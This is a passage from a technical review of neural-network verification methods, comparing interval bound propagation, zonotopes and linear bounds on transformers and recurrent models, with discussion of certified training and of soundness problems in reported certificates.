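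A second run, on five inputs, measured the width of the output bounds after both layers and confirmed that the radius determines whether the plain polynomial zonotope or IBP is tighter. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, the average width was 0.88 for the polynomial zonotope and 63.8 for IBP; at $\epsilon = 0.1$, it was 2,767 and 76.5. Interpolating between the measured radii puts the crossover at about 0.04. CPZ was tighter than both at all four radii, with widths from 0.49 to 8.9.

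Most of the plain zonotope's growth happens in the second layer's attention step. In a stage-by-stage record at $\epsilon = 0.05$, its width was 0.29 after the first layer and 6.64 after the second layer's attention. The softmax constraint reduced the latter width to 2.92. The final widths in this record were 1.40 without the constraint and 0.61 with it, far below the five-input averages of 127.5 and 6.1 at the same radius. Either a few inputs dominate the averages or the two experiments measured width differently.

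CPZ's advantage over IBP is smaller in wider networks. With 128 coordinates per token, CPZ's bounds took 54 seconds to compute and were 233 wide on average, against 1,142 for IBP. Both widths stayed almost constant as the radius rose from 0.01 to 0.1. They have probably reached a ceiling set by layer normalisation, so CPZ's bounds may not help to prove anything, even though they are about five times tighter.

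### How the Jacobian connector works

A small network already takes 237 seconds, so carrying a polynomial zonotope through BERT-tiny or GPT-2 in the same way is impractical. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace everything before the attention step of interest with the Jacobian connector, the linear formula described earlier. Call the replaced part $f$ and the original input $x_0$.

The verifier first computes the Jacobian $J$, whose column $j$ describes how each output coordinate responds to input coordinate $j$. Multiplying the columns by $\epsilon$ turns them into generators. All tokens share the same input factors, so effects that one input coordinate has on several tokens can cancel later. The verifier keeps only the largest columns, 64 of 1,024 for BERT-tiny and 128 of 6,144 for GPT-2. For token $t$, the resulting set is

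$$f_t(x_0) + \sum_{j \in K} \beta_j\,\epsilon J_{t,j} + \beta_{\text{rem}}\, r_t,$$

where $K$ contains the retained columns and every factor lies between −1 and 1. The remainder $r_t$ has to cover the dropped columns and the curvature of $f$. Apart from a small correction for variation between sampled points, its entry for coordinate $i$ is

$$\epsilon \max_{z} \lVert \nabla f_i(z) - \nabla f_i(x_0) \rVert_1 + \sum_{j \notin K} \epsilon\,|J_{ij}|.$$

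The first term limits the error of the linear formula by the largest change in the derivatives anywhere in the region.

On a four-layer test network, checking five inputs at every layer took about 45 seconds with the connector and 1,040 seconds with layer-by-layer propagation. Layer-by-layer propagation certified nothing on GPT-2's second layer.

### Why the deep-layer results are not proofs

As described earlier, Zhang and colleagues estimate the maximum in the remainder from sampled points and add a safety factor. They derive their proved alternative from the largest amount by which each layer can stretch a vector. On the four-layer network at $\epsilon = 0.005$, the two compare as follows:

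| Layers replaced | Sampled remainder | Proved remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0046 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 125 |

The proved remainder is up to about 2,000 times larger, which is too large to be useful. Before the learned scaling, a normalised vector with eight coordinates has no entry above $\sqrt7$, or about 2.6, so a remainder of 10.7 exceeds the whole possible range.

A sampled estimate can be far below a proved upper limit and still be too low. The small ratio between the two therefore shows only that they are far apart, although Zhang and colleagues take it as support for the estimate.

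A more basic problem is that the formula for the set multiplies the whole vector $r_t$ by one factor, which assumes that the errors in all of a token's coordinates rise and fall together. Suppose two coordinates each have an error of up to 0.1. The set includes the error pairs (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1) and the line between them, but not (0.1, −0.1). If a later step subtracts one coordinate from the other, the formula cancels the errors, although the difference could be off by 0.2. A larger safety factor lengthens the line but never covers (0.1, −0.1), so the set would be unsound as written, even with a proved $r_t$.

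An experiment with BERT-tiny on 30 sentences fits this diagnosis. The method certified 29 sentences when it retained 32 or 64 columns, but 27 when it retained 128 or more, and the average margin fell steadily as the number of columns rose. In a sound method, retaining more columns can only tighten the bounds, because dropping a column replaces its exact effect with a worst case. Here the dropped columns go into $r_t$, where their effects on the two logits can cancel.

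Some certified rates also exceed the attack limit. In the last layer of the four-layer network, for example, the certified rate is 85% and the attack limit is 80%. According to the table captions, both cover the same 40 queries, so 34 queries were certified but only 32 had no known counterexample. At least two certificates must therefore be false, unless the table contains an error. The 450 checks that found no false certificate don't conflict with this, because they covered the final outputs of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, not these attention queries.

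A larger discrepancy appears in GPT-2's first layer, where the method doesn't use the connector. A second query tests whether the token with the most attention at the original input keeps at least 20% of the attention. The table gives the reported percentages as counts out of 480.

| $\epsilon$ | Certified | No counterexample found | Minimum number of false certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 458 | 427 | 31 |
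| 0.002 | 452 | 366 | 86 |
| 0.005 | 410 | 215 | 195 |

Zhang and colleagues explain that the gradient search finds perturbations that random sampling misses. No attack can succeed inside a correctly certified region, so a stronger attack makes the contradiction worse. Their bounds on entropy, a measure of how evenly the attention is spread, have the same fault. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, the certified range was 0.044 wide on average, but attacks reached values spanning 0.049.

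The certifier and the attacks may have used different regions. GPT-2 normalises each vector before attention, and it is unclear from the description whether the certifier's box lies before or after that step. If the attacks' region was on the other side of the step, neither the two columns nor the first-layer rates for the top target would be comparable.

Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the rates for deeper layers are better read as estimates of how stable the attention is. They are also an uncertain guide to the methods' relative precision, because CPZ can benefit from the false cancellation and IBP can't. An earlier connector used a box, which avoids this problem by giving each coordinate's error its own factor but still relies on sampled derivatives. With the box, CPZ certified none of the queries in GPT-2's second layer and 43.8% of those in BERT-tiny's, compared with 92.5%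 with the later connector. Some of the increase must come from real dependencies that the box discards, but the experiments don't show how much.

### Verifying the final output

The connector can also replace a whole model. Zhang and colleagues checked whether BERT-tiny's predicted sentiment stays the same for 100 film-review sentences. At $\epsilon = 0.002$, the method certified 95% of them, taking 0.7 seconds per sentence. Attacks put the upper limit on the share that could be certified at 98%.

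They compared this with α-CROWN, which needed changes to the model because it could not process the original activation function. On ten sentences, it certified 90% at the two smaller radii and 80% at $\epsilon = 0.002$, in 11 to 12 seconds each. The altered model classified 90% of the sentences correctly, so if a certificate requires the correct label, α-CROWN certified every sentence it could have at the smaller radii. Its bounds also need no sampled error term. For a model of this size, backward linear bounds may therefore be the better choice for anyone who needs a proof, even though they took about 16 times as long.

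For GPT-2, the query was whether the most likely next token stays the same. Computing derivatives for all 50,257 tokens would take too long, so the method uses the connector only for the 20 most likely. For the rest, it uses 20 samples to estimate how far the model's last internal vector can move, doubles that estimate, and checks that none of these tokens could become more likely than the top one.

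| $\epsilon$ | Certified | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

The safety factor has a large effect on the last row, where the rate was 54% with a factor of 1.5 instead of 2. Zhang and colleagues also give a rate of 90% at this radius for the 20 most likely tokens alone. They infer this by assuming that every uncertified prompt that survived the attacks failed only the check on the remaining tokens. That assumption makes the rate equal to the attack limit, so it is little evidence of the method's precision.

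### Zonotopes on other language models

*Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) used zonotopes to test whether a classifier treats gendered words alike. The classifier predicts from a census record, written as a sentence, whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. Before the classifier was trained, the embedding layer was trained to place gendered words close together. As a result, "male" and "female" were each among the other's 50 nearest neighbours, and all 50 neighbours of each word lay within 0.0003 of it. A box of that radius around every word therefore covers real substitutions, unlike the BERT-tiny boxes, which contain only the original tokens.

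Chen and colleagues certified 90% of 50 sentences at this radius with eight transformer blocks and 12% with ten, although both models had an accuracy of 88%. They suggest that the deeper model may be harder to verify or may really be unfair. Looser bounds are a plausible cause, since zonotope errors compound from block to block, but the certified rates can't distinguish these explanations without an attack limit. The certified rate for a three-block classifier of toxic comments was 50%.

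*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) verified parts of GPT-2 with CORA, a zonotope-based toolbox. It studied sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a short list of active features and then reconstruct the vector. The verifier had to bound the reconstruction error for every vector in a box. The median time on a laptop was about 1.4 minutes per input and block, which covers a search of up to 12 verification calls, each limited to 10 seconds.

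None of that time was spent on attention. Ladner and Althoff built a new box at each layer from the vectors of reworded sentences, because sets carried through attention often become too loose to be useful. Joining the layers into one proof would require each layer's output set to fit inside the next layer's box. They estimate that the boxes at layer 6 are about five times too small for this.

Combining intervals with zonotopes made the computation practical. The autoencoder has 24,576 ReLUs, but its first operation is an affine map of a box, for which interval limits are exact. The verifier uses those limits to choose all the ReLU lines, then merges the layers into one 768 × 768 matrix. This gives the same bounds as building the 24,576-dimensional zonotope, in about 1/32 of the time.

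Precision still fell quickly as the region grew. For the layer 6 autoencoder, the median certified limit on the error was 11 at $\epsilon = 0.01$, 320 at 0.1 and 51,200 at 0.5. Unstable neurons are a likely cause, since on average 74 features were active at the original vector and about 8,400 were active somewhere in the box around its rewordings.

Running time can depend as much on the software as on the choice of method. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, which works out in advance every step that depends only on a network's architecture. In exact arithmetic, it computes the same bounds as the general program it replaces. On CPUs, it ran DeepZ 522 times faster than the older tool ERAN, and DeepPoly 87 times faster. On GPUs, it ran DeepPoly about six times faster than auto_LiRPA, the library behind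 α,β-CROWN.

The largest networks they name are image classifiers, so these figures don't give a time for attention. The figures do show that one program can run the same zonotope calculation several hundred times faster than another. A comparison such as 237 seconds for CPZ and 6 seconds for CROWN therefore partly reflects how much effort went into each implementation.

Luna, another fast program, cannot yet run a standard transformer because its list of supported operations includes neither softmax nor layer normalisation. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) reports that Luna's bounds are comparable to or tighter than auto_LiRPA's and usually take less time to compute.

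### What a radius ratio would mean for volume

No published study appears to compare the volume verified by interval and zonotope propagation on the same transformer embeddings. Xie and Alanwar compare certified radii for the two methods around the same token embeddings, but in recurrent networks. Ladner and Althoff report that retraining an autoencoder cut its certified error by about 90%, which they convert into a volume ratio of $10^{-779}$. This ratio measures the volume of possible output errors, not the volume of inputs that the proof covers.

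The BERT-tiny results allow a rough estimate of the difference in verified volume. In the first layer, IBP certified 94.4% of queries at $\epsilon = 0.002$, and CPZ certified 93.8% at $\epsilon = 0.005$. CPZ's boxes were thus 2.5 times as wide at nearly the same certified rate. Each box has 1,024 dimensions (eight tokens of 128 coordinates), so the volume of a CPZ box was $2.5^{1024}$, or about $10^{407}$, times that of an IBP box.

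The same ratio of radii gives a very different volume if only one token may vary:

| Radius ratio | One token (128 dimensions) | Eight tokens (1,024 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $10^{5}$ | $10^{42}$ |
| 1.5 | $10^{23}$ | $10^{180}$ |
| 2.5 | $10^{51}$ | $10^{407}$ |

Comparing the methods at a fixed radius gives a much smaller ratio. In BERT-tiny's second layer at $\epsilon = 0.002$, CPZ certified 74 queries and IBP certified 3. All the boxes have the same volume, so counting one box per certified query would give CPZ about 25 times as much verified volume. Even that count is questionable, because the 16 queries for each sentence share one box, and a method may certify only some of them.

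A direct study would measure the largest radius each method can certify for each sentence, using a property of the final output. The ratio of these radii would be more informative than the ratio of volumes because it doesn't depend on how many tokens may vary.

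## When interval bounds are precise enough

IBP proves little about most deep networks after ordinary training, but a developer who controls the training or the architecture can make its bounds much more precise. In Xie and Alanwar's recurrent text classifiers, IBP overstated the fall in margin over very small regions by factors of 508 to 178,000 after ordinary training, but by only 1.65 to 2.01 after training that used interval bounds.

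### The IBP training loss

Certified training includes the verifier's bound in the loss that the optimiser minimises. Let $m_j(x) = f_y(x) - f_j(x)$ be the margin over rival class $j$, and let $\underline{m}_j$ be IBP's lower bound on this margin over the box around $x$. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the loss as a weighted sum. With the usual cross-entropy loss, it is

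$$\kappa \ln\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-m_j(x)}\Bigr) + (1-\kappa) \ln\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_j}\Bigr).$$

The term weighted by $\kappa$ is the ordinary loss at the original input, and the other term is the loss at the worst margins that IBP cannot rule out. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 4 at the input, but IBP's lower bound is −1. The ordinary loss is then 0.02 and the loss on the bound is 1.31, so training adjusts the network's weights mainly to raise the bound.

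Training starts with $\kappa$ near 1 and a tiny region, then gradually lowers $\kappa$ and enlarges the region. This took hundreds of passes through the data in Gowal and colleagues' original version, because a sudden start made training unstable.

Training with a loss on the IBP bound favours weights that make the boxes tight. Suppose an input $x$ reaches an output through two hidden neurons, and the products of the weights along the two paths are 3 and −1. The output is $2x$, so its true radius is $2\epsilon$, but IBP adds the paths' absolute values and gets $4\epsilon$. Path products of 2 and 0 compute the same function with an IBP radius of $2\epsilon$. Both networks have the same ordinary loss, but the second has a lower loss on the bound, so training moves towards it.

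This also explains the loss of accuracy, because a network that avoids cancellation can represent fewer functions. Mao and colleagues compared five training methods on small colour photographs, using the four-layer classifier whose tightness figures appeared earlier. PGD is ordinary adversarial training. COLT is a certified training method that uses no interval bounds, IBP-R uses them as a weak penalty, and SABR propagates a small box around an adversarial input.

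| Training | Tightness (2/255) | Accuracy | Certified | Tightness (8/255) | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given | 0.007 | 69.3% | not given |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

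Plain IBP training lowered accuracy by 18 points compared with PGD at the smaller radius and by 27 points at the larger one. It also had the lowest certified rate at the smaller radius. A stronger verifier can certify networks on which boxes are loose, so training for nearly exact boxes reduced accuracy unnecessarily there. At the larger radius, however, the two methods with the tightest boxes certified the most images.

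The network's depth and width matter too. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP, the certified rate on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell. Widening the layers kept raising the rate, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

### Why tighter bounds trained worse networks

Early experiments found that tighter bounds trained worse networks, even though they penalise fewer failures that cannot happen. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) trained the same classifier of handwritten digits with five methods and certified each resulting network with the method used to train it. It measured each method's tightness by applying the method to one ordinarily trained network and taking the area under the curve of certified rate against radius, so a higher number means tighter bounds.

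| Method used in training | Tightness | Certified at $\epsilon = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Hybrid zonotope (hBox) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN with IBP bounds inside the network | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN / DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The hybrid zonotope's bounds are provably at least as tight as IBP's on every network. With the best possible weights, it must therefore certify at least as many images as IBP can with any weights. It certified fewer in practice, so the optimiser must have failed to find those weights.

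Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss, discontinuity and sensitivity. A tiny change in a weight can switch DeepPoly's lower line from $y = 0$ to $y = x$. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a one-neuron network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) + 1$, for $x$ between −1 and 1. DeepPoly's lower bound on the output is 1 when $w \le 0$ and $w$ when $w > 0$, so it drops from 1 to nearly 0 as $w$ rises past 0.

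Suppose we train to raise this bound, starting at $w = 0.1$, where the bound is 0.1. The gradient points towards larger $w$, although lowering $w$ to 0 would make the bound jump to 1. IBP's lower bound has no jump, and its value of 1 is exact for every $w$ up to 1.

The hybrid zonotope also has jumps, because it replaces a neuron's formula with an interval as soon as the neuron becomes unstable. DeepZ's slope, $u/(u-l)$, changes continuously, so it avoids these jumps. But DeepZ's loss can change sharply with small changes in the weights, because each slope depends on all the earlier weights and the slopes multiply from layer to layer.

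### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over randomly shifted weights. Averaging turns a jump into a slope that the optimiser can follow and can remove shallow local minima. On a small image classifier, shifts with a standard deviation of 0.000001 had little effect, 0.00005 removed a bad minimum from DeepPoly's loss, and 0.0005 flattened the loss almost completely.

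Their first method, PGPE, estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at pairs of opposite shifts. The table gives certified rates for a three-layer network. The same branch-and-bound verifier checked every network, regardless of the bounds used to train it.

| Data and radius | IBP, ordinary | DeepPoly, ordinary | IBP, smoothed | DeepPoly, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
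| Digits, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Colour photographs, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| Colour photographs, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

With smoothing, DeepPoly beat IBP in every row, as its tighter bounds would suggest. But ordinary IBP training still did best at the two larger radii. PGPE's 256 samples cover only 128 directions in weight space, which slows training and may explain why smoothing made IBP worse.

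A second method averages ordinary gradients at two shifted points and runs up to 40 times faster. On a five-layer network at 2/255, it raised DeepPoly's certified rate from 53.2% to 54.9%. Even without smoothing, DeepPoly beat plain IBP, which reached 45.4%. The paradox therefore does not always hold, and it seems weakest for small regions and deeper networks, where precision matters most.

IBP training also scales to larger networks than DeepPoly training. Balauca and colleagues lacked the computing resources for DeepPoly training on the standard seven-layer network, which has 17 million parameters. Their best result at 2/255 was 59.3%, on a network of 1.25 million parameters. A loss that mixes IBP with adversarial training reached 63.2% on the larger network.

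### Certified training in 2026

IBP is still the usual bound for training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that all recent leading methods are based on it. Most of these methods now combine interval bounds with adversarial attacks. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises $\alpha$ times the loss on the IBP bound plus $1-\alpha$ times the loss at an adversarial input. This combined loss is not a sound bound, but a sound verifier checks the network after training.

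Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP with the same automated search, using 300 trials for each method and benchmark. They compared each method's best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, rather than a single setting. On colour photographs at radius 8/255, all four methods performed similarly, and plain IBP, from 2018, was still among the best when ordinary accuracy was the priority. They conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. At smaller radii, SABR and MTL-IBP were clearly better.

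Poor tuning explains part of the older methods' reported weakness. IBP did better with more weight on the ordinary loss and longer warm-up periods than earlier studies used, and CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6 points of ordinary accuracy over the best published result at 2/255. Many earlier papers also chose their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images, every method's results got worse, so the published figures overstate how well these networks work on new data.

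Lower ordinary accuracy remains the main drawback. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) tries to reduce this loss by training a student network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained teacher. IBP bounds the student's features over the whole region, which gives an upper limit on how far they can be from the teacher's. De Palma reports significantly better trade-offs but says the ordinary accuracy of certified networks is still far from ideal. All these 2026 results are for images.

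### Training against word substitutions

Interval methods suit word substitutions because a box can enclose a word's embedding and those of its synonyms. Two papers from 2019, one led by Robin Jia and one by Po-Sen Huang, introduced such certificates. Xie and Alanwar use the same threat model for film reviews, with up to eight neighbours per word. One IBP pass covers every combination of substitutions.

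Without certified training, none of their networks could be certified against these substitutions. A convolutional network, for example, had 90% accuracy but a 0% certified rate. IBP training lowered its accuracy to 80–83% and raised its certified rate to 56%.

A tighter method didn't help on the recurrent networks in their first training study. CROWN-IBP certified 9–48% of documents, compared with 38.5–59% for plain IBP, and did worse on every network. It draws linear bounds between interval limits inside the network, and in this implementation those limits were looser than plain IBP's. (Both ranges appear to count only documents that the network also classified correctly.)

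A poor classifier can have a high certified rate. On a two-class task, one IBP-trained model provably kept its prediction on 96.5% of documents, but only 56.5% of its predictions were correct.

Another approach is to train the embeddings first, as Chen and colleagues did to place gendered words close together. For two similar words at distance $d$, the loss is $\alpha d$, which pulls them together. For two dissimilar words, it is $\max(0, c - d)$, which pushes them apart until the distance reaches $c$. The embeddings then stay fixed while the classifier learns.

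A sentence is certified if the zonotope verifier's certified radius is at least the distance from each relevant word to its furthest substitute. Moving the substitutes closer to the original words makes this check easier to pass with any verifier, including IBP, as long as the later layers don't learn to magnify the small differences that remain.

The nearest neighbours used as substitutes may differ from what a person would call synonyms. For toxic terms, they included word fragments such as "##ore", and a real synonym might not be covered if it was further away after training.

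### Recurrent layers that suit boxes

Architecture can prevent some of IBP's losses without special training. Mamba, a language-model architecture, reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a state of fixed size. Each coordinate of the state follows its own rule,

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad 0 \le a_t < 1,$$

where $a_t$ is the share of the old state that the layer keeps and $u_t$ is what the new token adds. Both depend on the input, so IBP first computes an interval for each.

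Xie and Alanwar prove that, given these intervals, IBP loses no precision from one step to the next. Suppose $a_t$ always lies between 0.8 and 0.9, and $u_t$ between −0.1 and 0.1. The IBP radius follows $r_t = 0.9\,r_{t-1} + 0.1$ and converges to 1. The true state also approaches 1 if $a_t = 0.9$ and $u_t = 0.1$ at every step. The rule never mixes coordinates or changes their signs, so there are no cancellations for IBP to miss, unlike in the earlier example of a rotating state.

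IBP can still lose precision within each step. It treats $a_t$ and $u_t$ as independent, although the same token determines both, and computing their intervals adds error. This is why looseness was so high in the ordinarily trained models, but it hardly depended on context length. As the context grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens, the median looseness of ten models changed by factors of only 0.69 to 1.06.

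Some related layers use complex numbers for $a_t$, which rotate the state. For two such trained models, the looseness of boxes averaged about $5 \times 10^{65}$ even without added context. Propagating discs instead of boxes through the same weights reduced the looseness to between 5,000 and 6,000, and it stayed near that level for contexts of any length.

### Where boxes collapse with distance

GRUs and LSTMs are older recurrent networks whose gates depend on the previous state. An uncertain state makes the gates uncertain, and the gates then multiply that same state. In Xie and Alanwar's trained models, the effect of a small change typically shrank as the network processed more tokens, but IBP's rule made the interval radius grow by 17% to 130% per token.

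They let one token's embedding vary and found the largest radius at which each method could certify the prediction. The zonotopes kept all 64 factors of the varying token, plus up to 256 or 2,048 other generators, and enclosed the rest in a box. The table gives median certified radii for one set of trained models, by the token's distance from the end of the text.

| Model and method | 1 token | 16 | 128 | 512 | 1,024 |
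|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, box | 0.022 | 0.0000001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRU, zonotope (2,048) | 0.046 | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |
| LSTM, box | 0.030 | 0.000002 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM, zonotope (2,048) | 0.078 | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| Mamba, box | 0.00007 | 0.00006 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |
| Mamba, zonotope (256) | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.016 | not run |
| S4D-type, box | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
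| S4D-type, zonotope (256) | 0.019 | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.036 | not run |

The S4D-type model follows the same rule as Mamba but with a fixed $a$. For both models, the box's radius grows with distance because distant tokens affect the prediction less. Mamba's boxes are still far from tight, as the zonotope's radius is about 110 times larger than the box's for the nearest token and 30 times larger at 512 tokens. On the S4D-type model, this ratio falls from 10 to 1.1 with distance, so boxes are nearly as good as zonotopes for distant tokens.

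At a distance of 1,024 tokens, computing one zonotope bound with 2,048 generators took as much time as 19 to 33 box evaluations on the GRUs and 35 to 47 on the LSTMs. These ratios slightly understate the zonotopes' relative running time, because the box calculation covered the whole text and the zonotope calculation covered only the part after the varying token.

The next table gives, for each budget, the longest tested distance at which at least half of the documents kept at least a tenth of the radius certified for the nearest token. This distance increases with the budget.

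| Generators | 256 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 1 | 64 | 128 | 512 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| LSTM | 16 | 128 | 512 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

At a distance of 1,024, the longest tested, raising the budget from 256 to 16,384 generators increased the time for one bound from about 5 seconds to 48 for the GRU and 71 for the LSTM. A box bound took about 0.4 seconds.

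### Predictions that failed

Xie and Alanwar recorded their predictions before the main experiments, and several were wrong. They expected the zonotope with 2,048 generators to keep a tenth of its nearest-token radius at distance 1,024 on at least 80% of documents. It did so on no documents for the GRUs and on 14% to 58.5% of documents for the LSTMs, depending on the training run.

The smaller zonotope was also expected to certify at least 99% of the radius that the box certified, on at least 80% of documents at every distance. On the S4D-type models at distance 512, it did so for only 28% to 52.5% of documents, probably because the certified radii are much larger there and the zonotope's approximations of curved functions get worse as the region grows.

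The Mamba models and those based on minGRU, a simplified GRU whose gates ignore the previous state, lost most of their certificates for unlimited contexts when trained with IBP on ordinary documents. This contradicted another prediction, that such training would also give certificates for unlimited contexts. In both architectures, a coordinate that forgets slowly also takes in little from each token. With $a = 0.9999$, its interval reaches only 5% of its final radius in a 512-token training document. The training loss therefore hardly penalises such a coordinate, although its interval becomes wide in a long context.

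A second study therefore added a bound that covers any number of repetitions of a block of context, and set a minimum rate at which each coordinate forgets. The minGRU-type models reached 83.7% accuracy and were certified for every number of repetitions on 72.2% of documents, only 2.8 points below the certified rate without added context. Mamba's accuracy fell below 78% in two of three training runs. The models with the minimum forgetting rate had also forgotten the document after 4,096 further tokens, so part of their robustness to long contexts came from a short memory.

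The guarantee for unlimited contexts is narrow in other ways. When the context could repeat one common token any number of times, the same training produced certificates for 85.5% of documents with Mamba and 75.7% with the minGRU-type models. It produced none for either when the context could use any of the eight most common tokens. All the recurrent models had two layers of width 64, and none was pretrained.

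### Choosing a method

A quick test shows whether IBP is likely to be enough for a given network. Let $m$ be the margin at the original input, and let $D$ be the sum of the absolute values of its derivatives with respect to the input coordinates. Xie and Alanwar's looseness $R$ is the fall in IBP's margin bound over a small box, divided by $\epsilon D$. Computing it takes one gradient and one IBP pass. While the network stays nearly linear, IBP can certify a radius of about

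$$\epsilon \approx \frac{m}{R\,D}.$$

With a margin of $m = 4$ and $D = 200$, even a perfect method could verify a radius of only about 0.02. IBP verifies a radius of 0.01 for a network with looseness $R = 2$, but only 0.00004 for one with $R = 500$. If the required radius is 0.001, IBP is precise enough for the first network, but the second needs a more precise method. A larger margin increases the radius that both methods can verify, but it rarely makes up for a looseness in the hundreds.

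Depth is the main reason to expect a high $R$. In an ordinary network, interval bounds may be precise enough for one layer of attention and useless for the next, as they were in BERT-tiny. If the developer can retrain the network, an IBP-based loss can bring $R$ close to 1 but lowers accuracy. For a pretrained model with fixed weights, zonotopes or backward linear bounds are the better choice beyond the first layer or so.

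Boxes can be tighter than zonotopes on large regions, as they were in the S4D-type models and in Zhang and colleagues' small transformer. Computing both and keeping the tighter bound is therefore safer.

When compute is limited, it makes sense to run IBP on every query and use the zonotope only where IBP fails. If a zonotope bound takes as much compute as 40 box evaluations and IBP certifies 90% of the queries, the average query takes $1 + 0.1 \times 40 = 5$ box evaluations instead of 40. If IBP certifies none, the average rises only to 41. An attack can then remove queries that have a real counterexample before a slower verifier runs on the rest.

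Long time limits for that last step may add little. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on colour photographs, the best trade-offs stayed the same, and the total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208.
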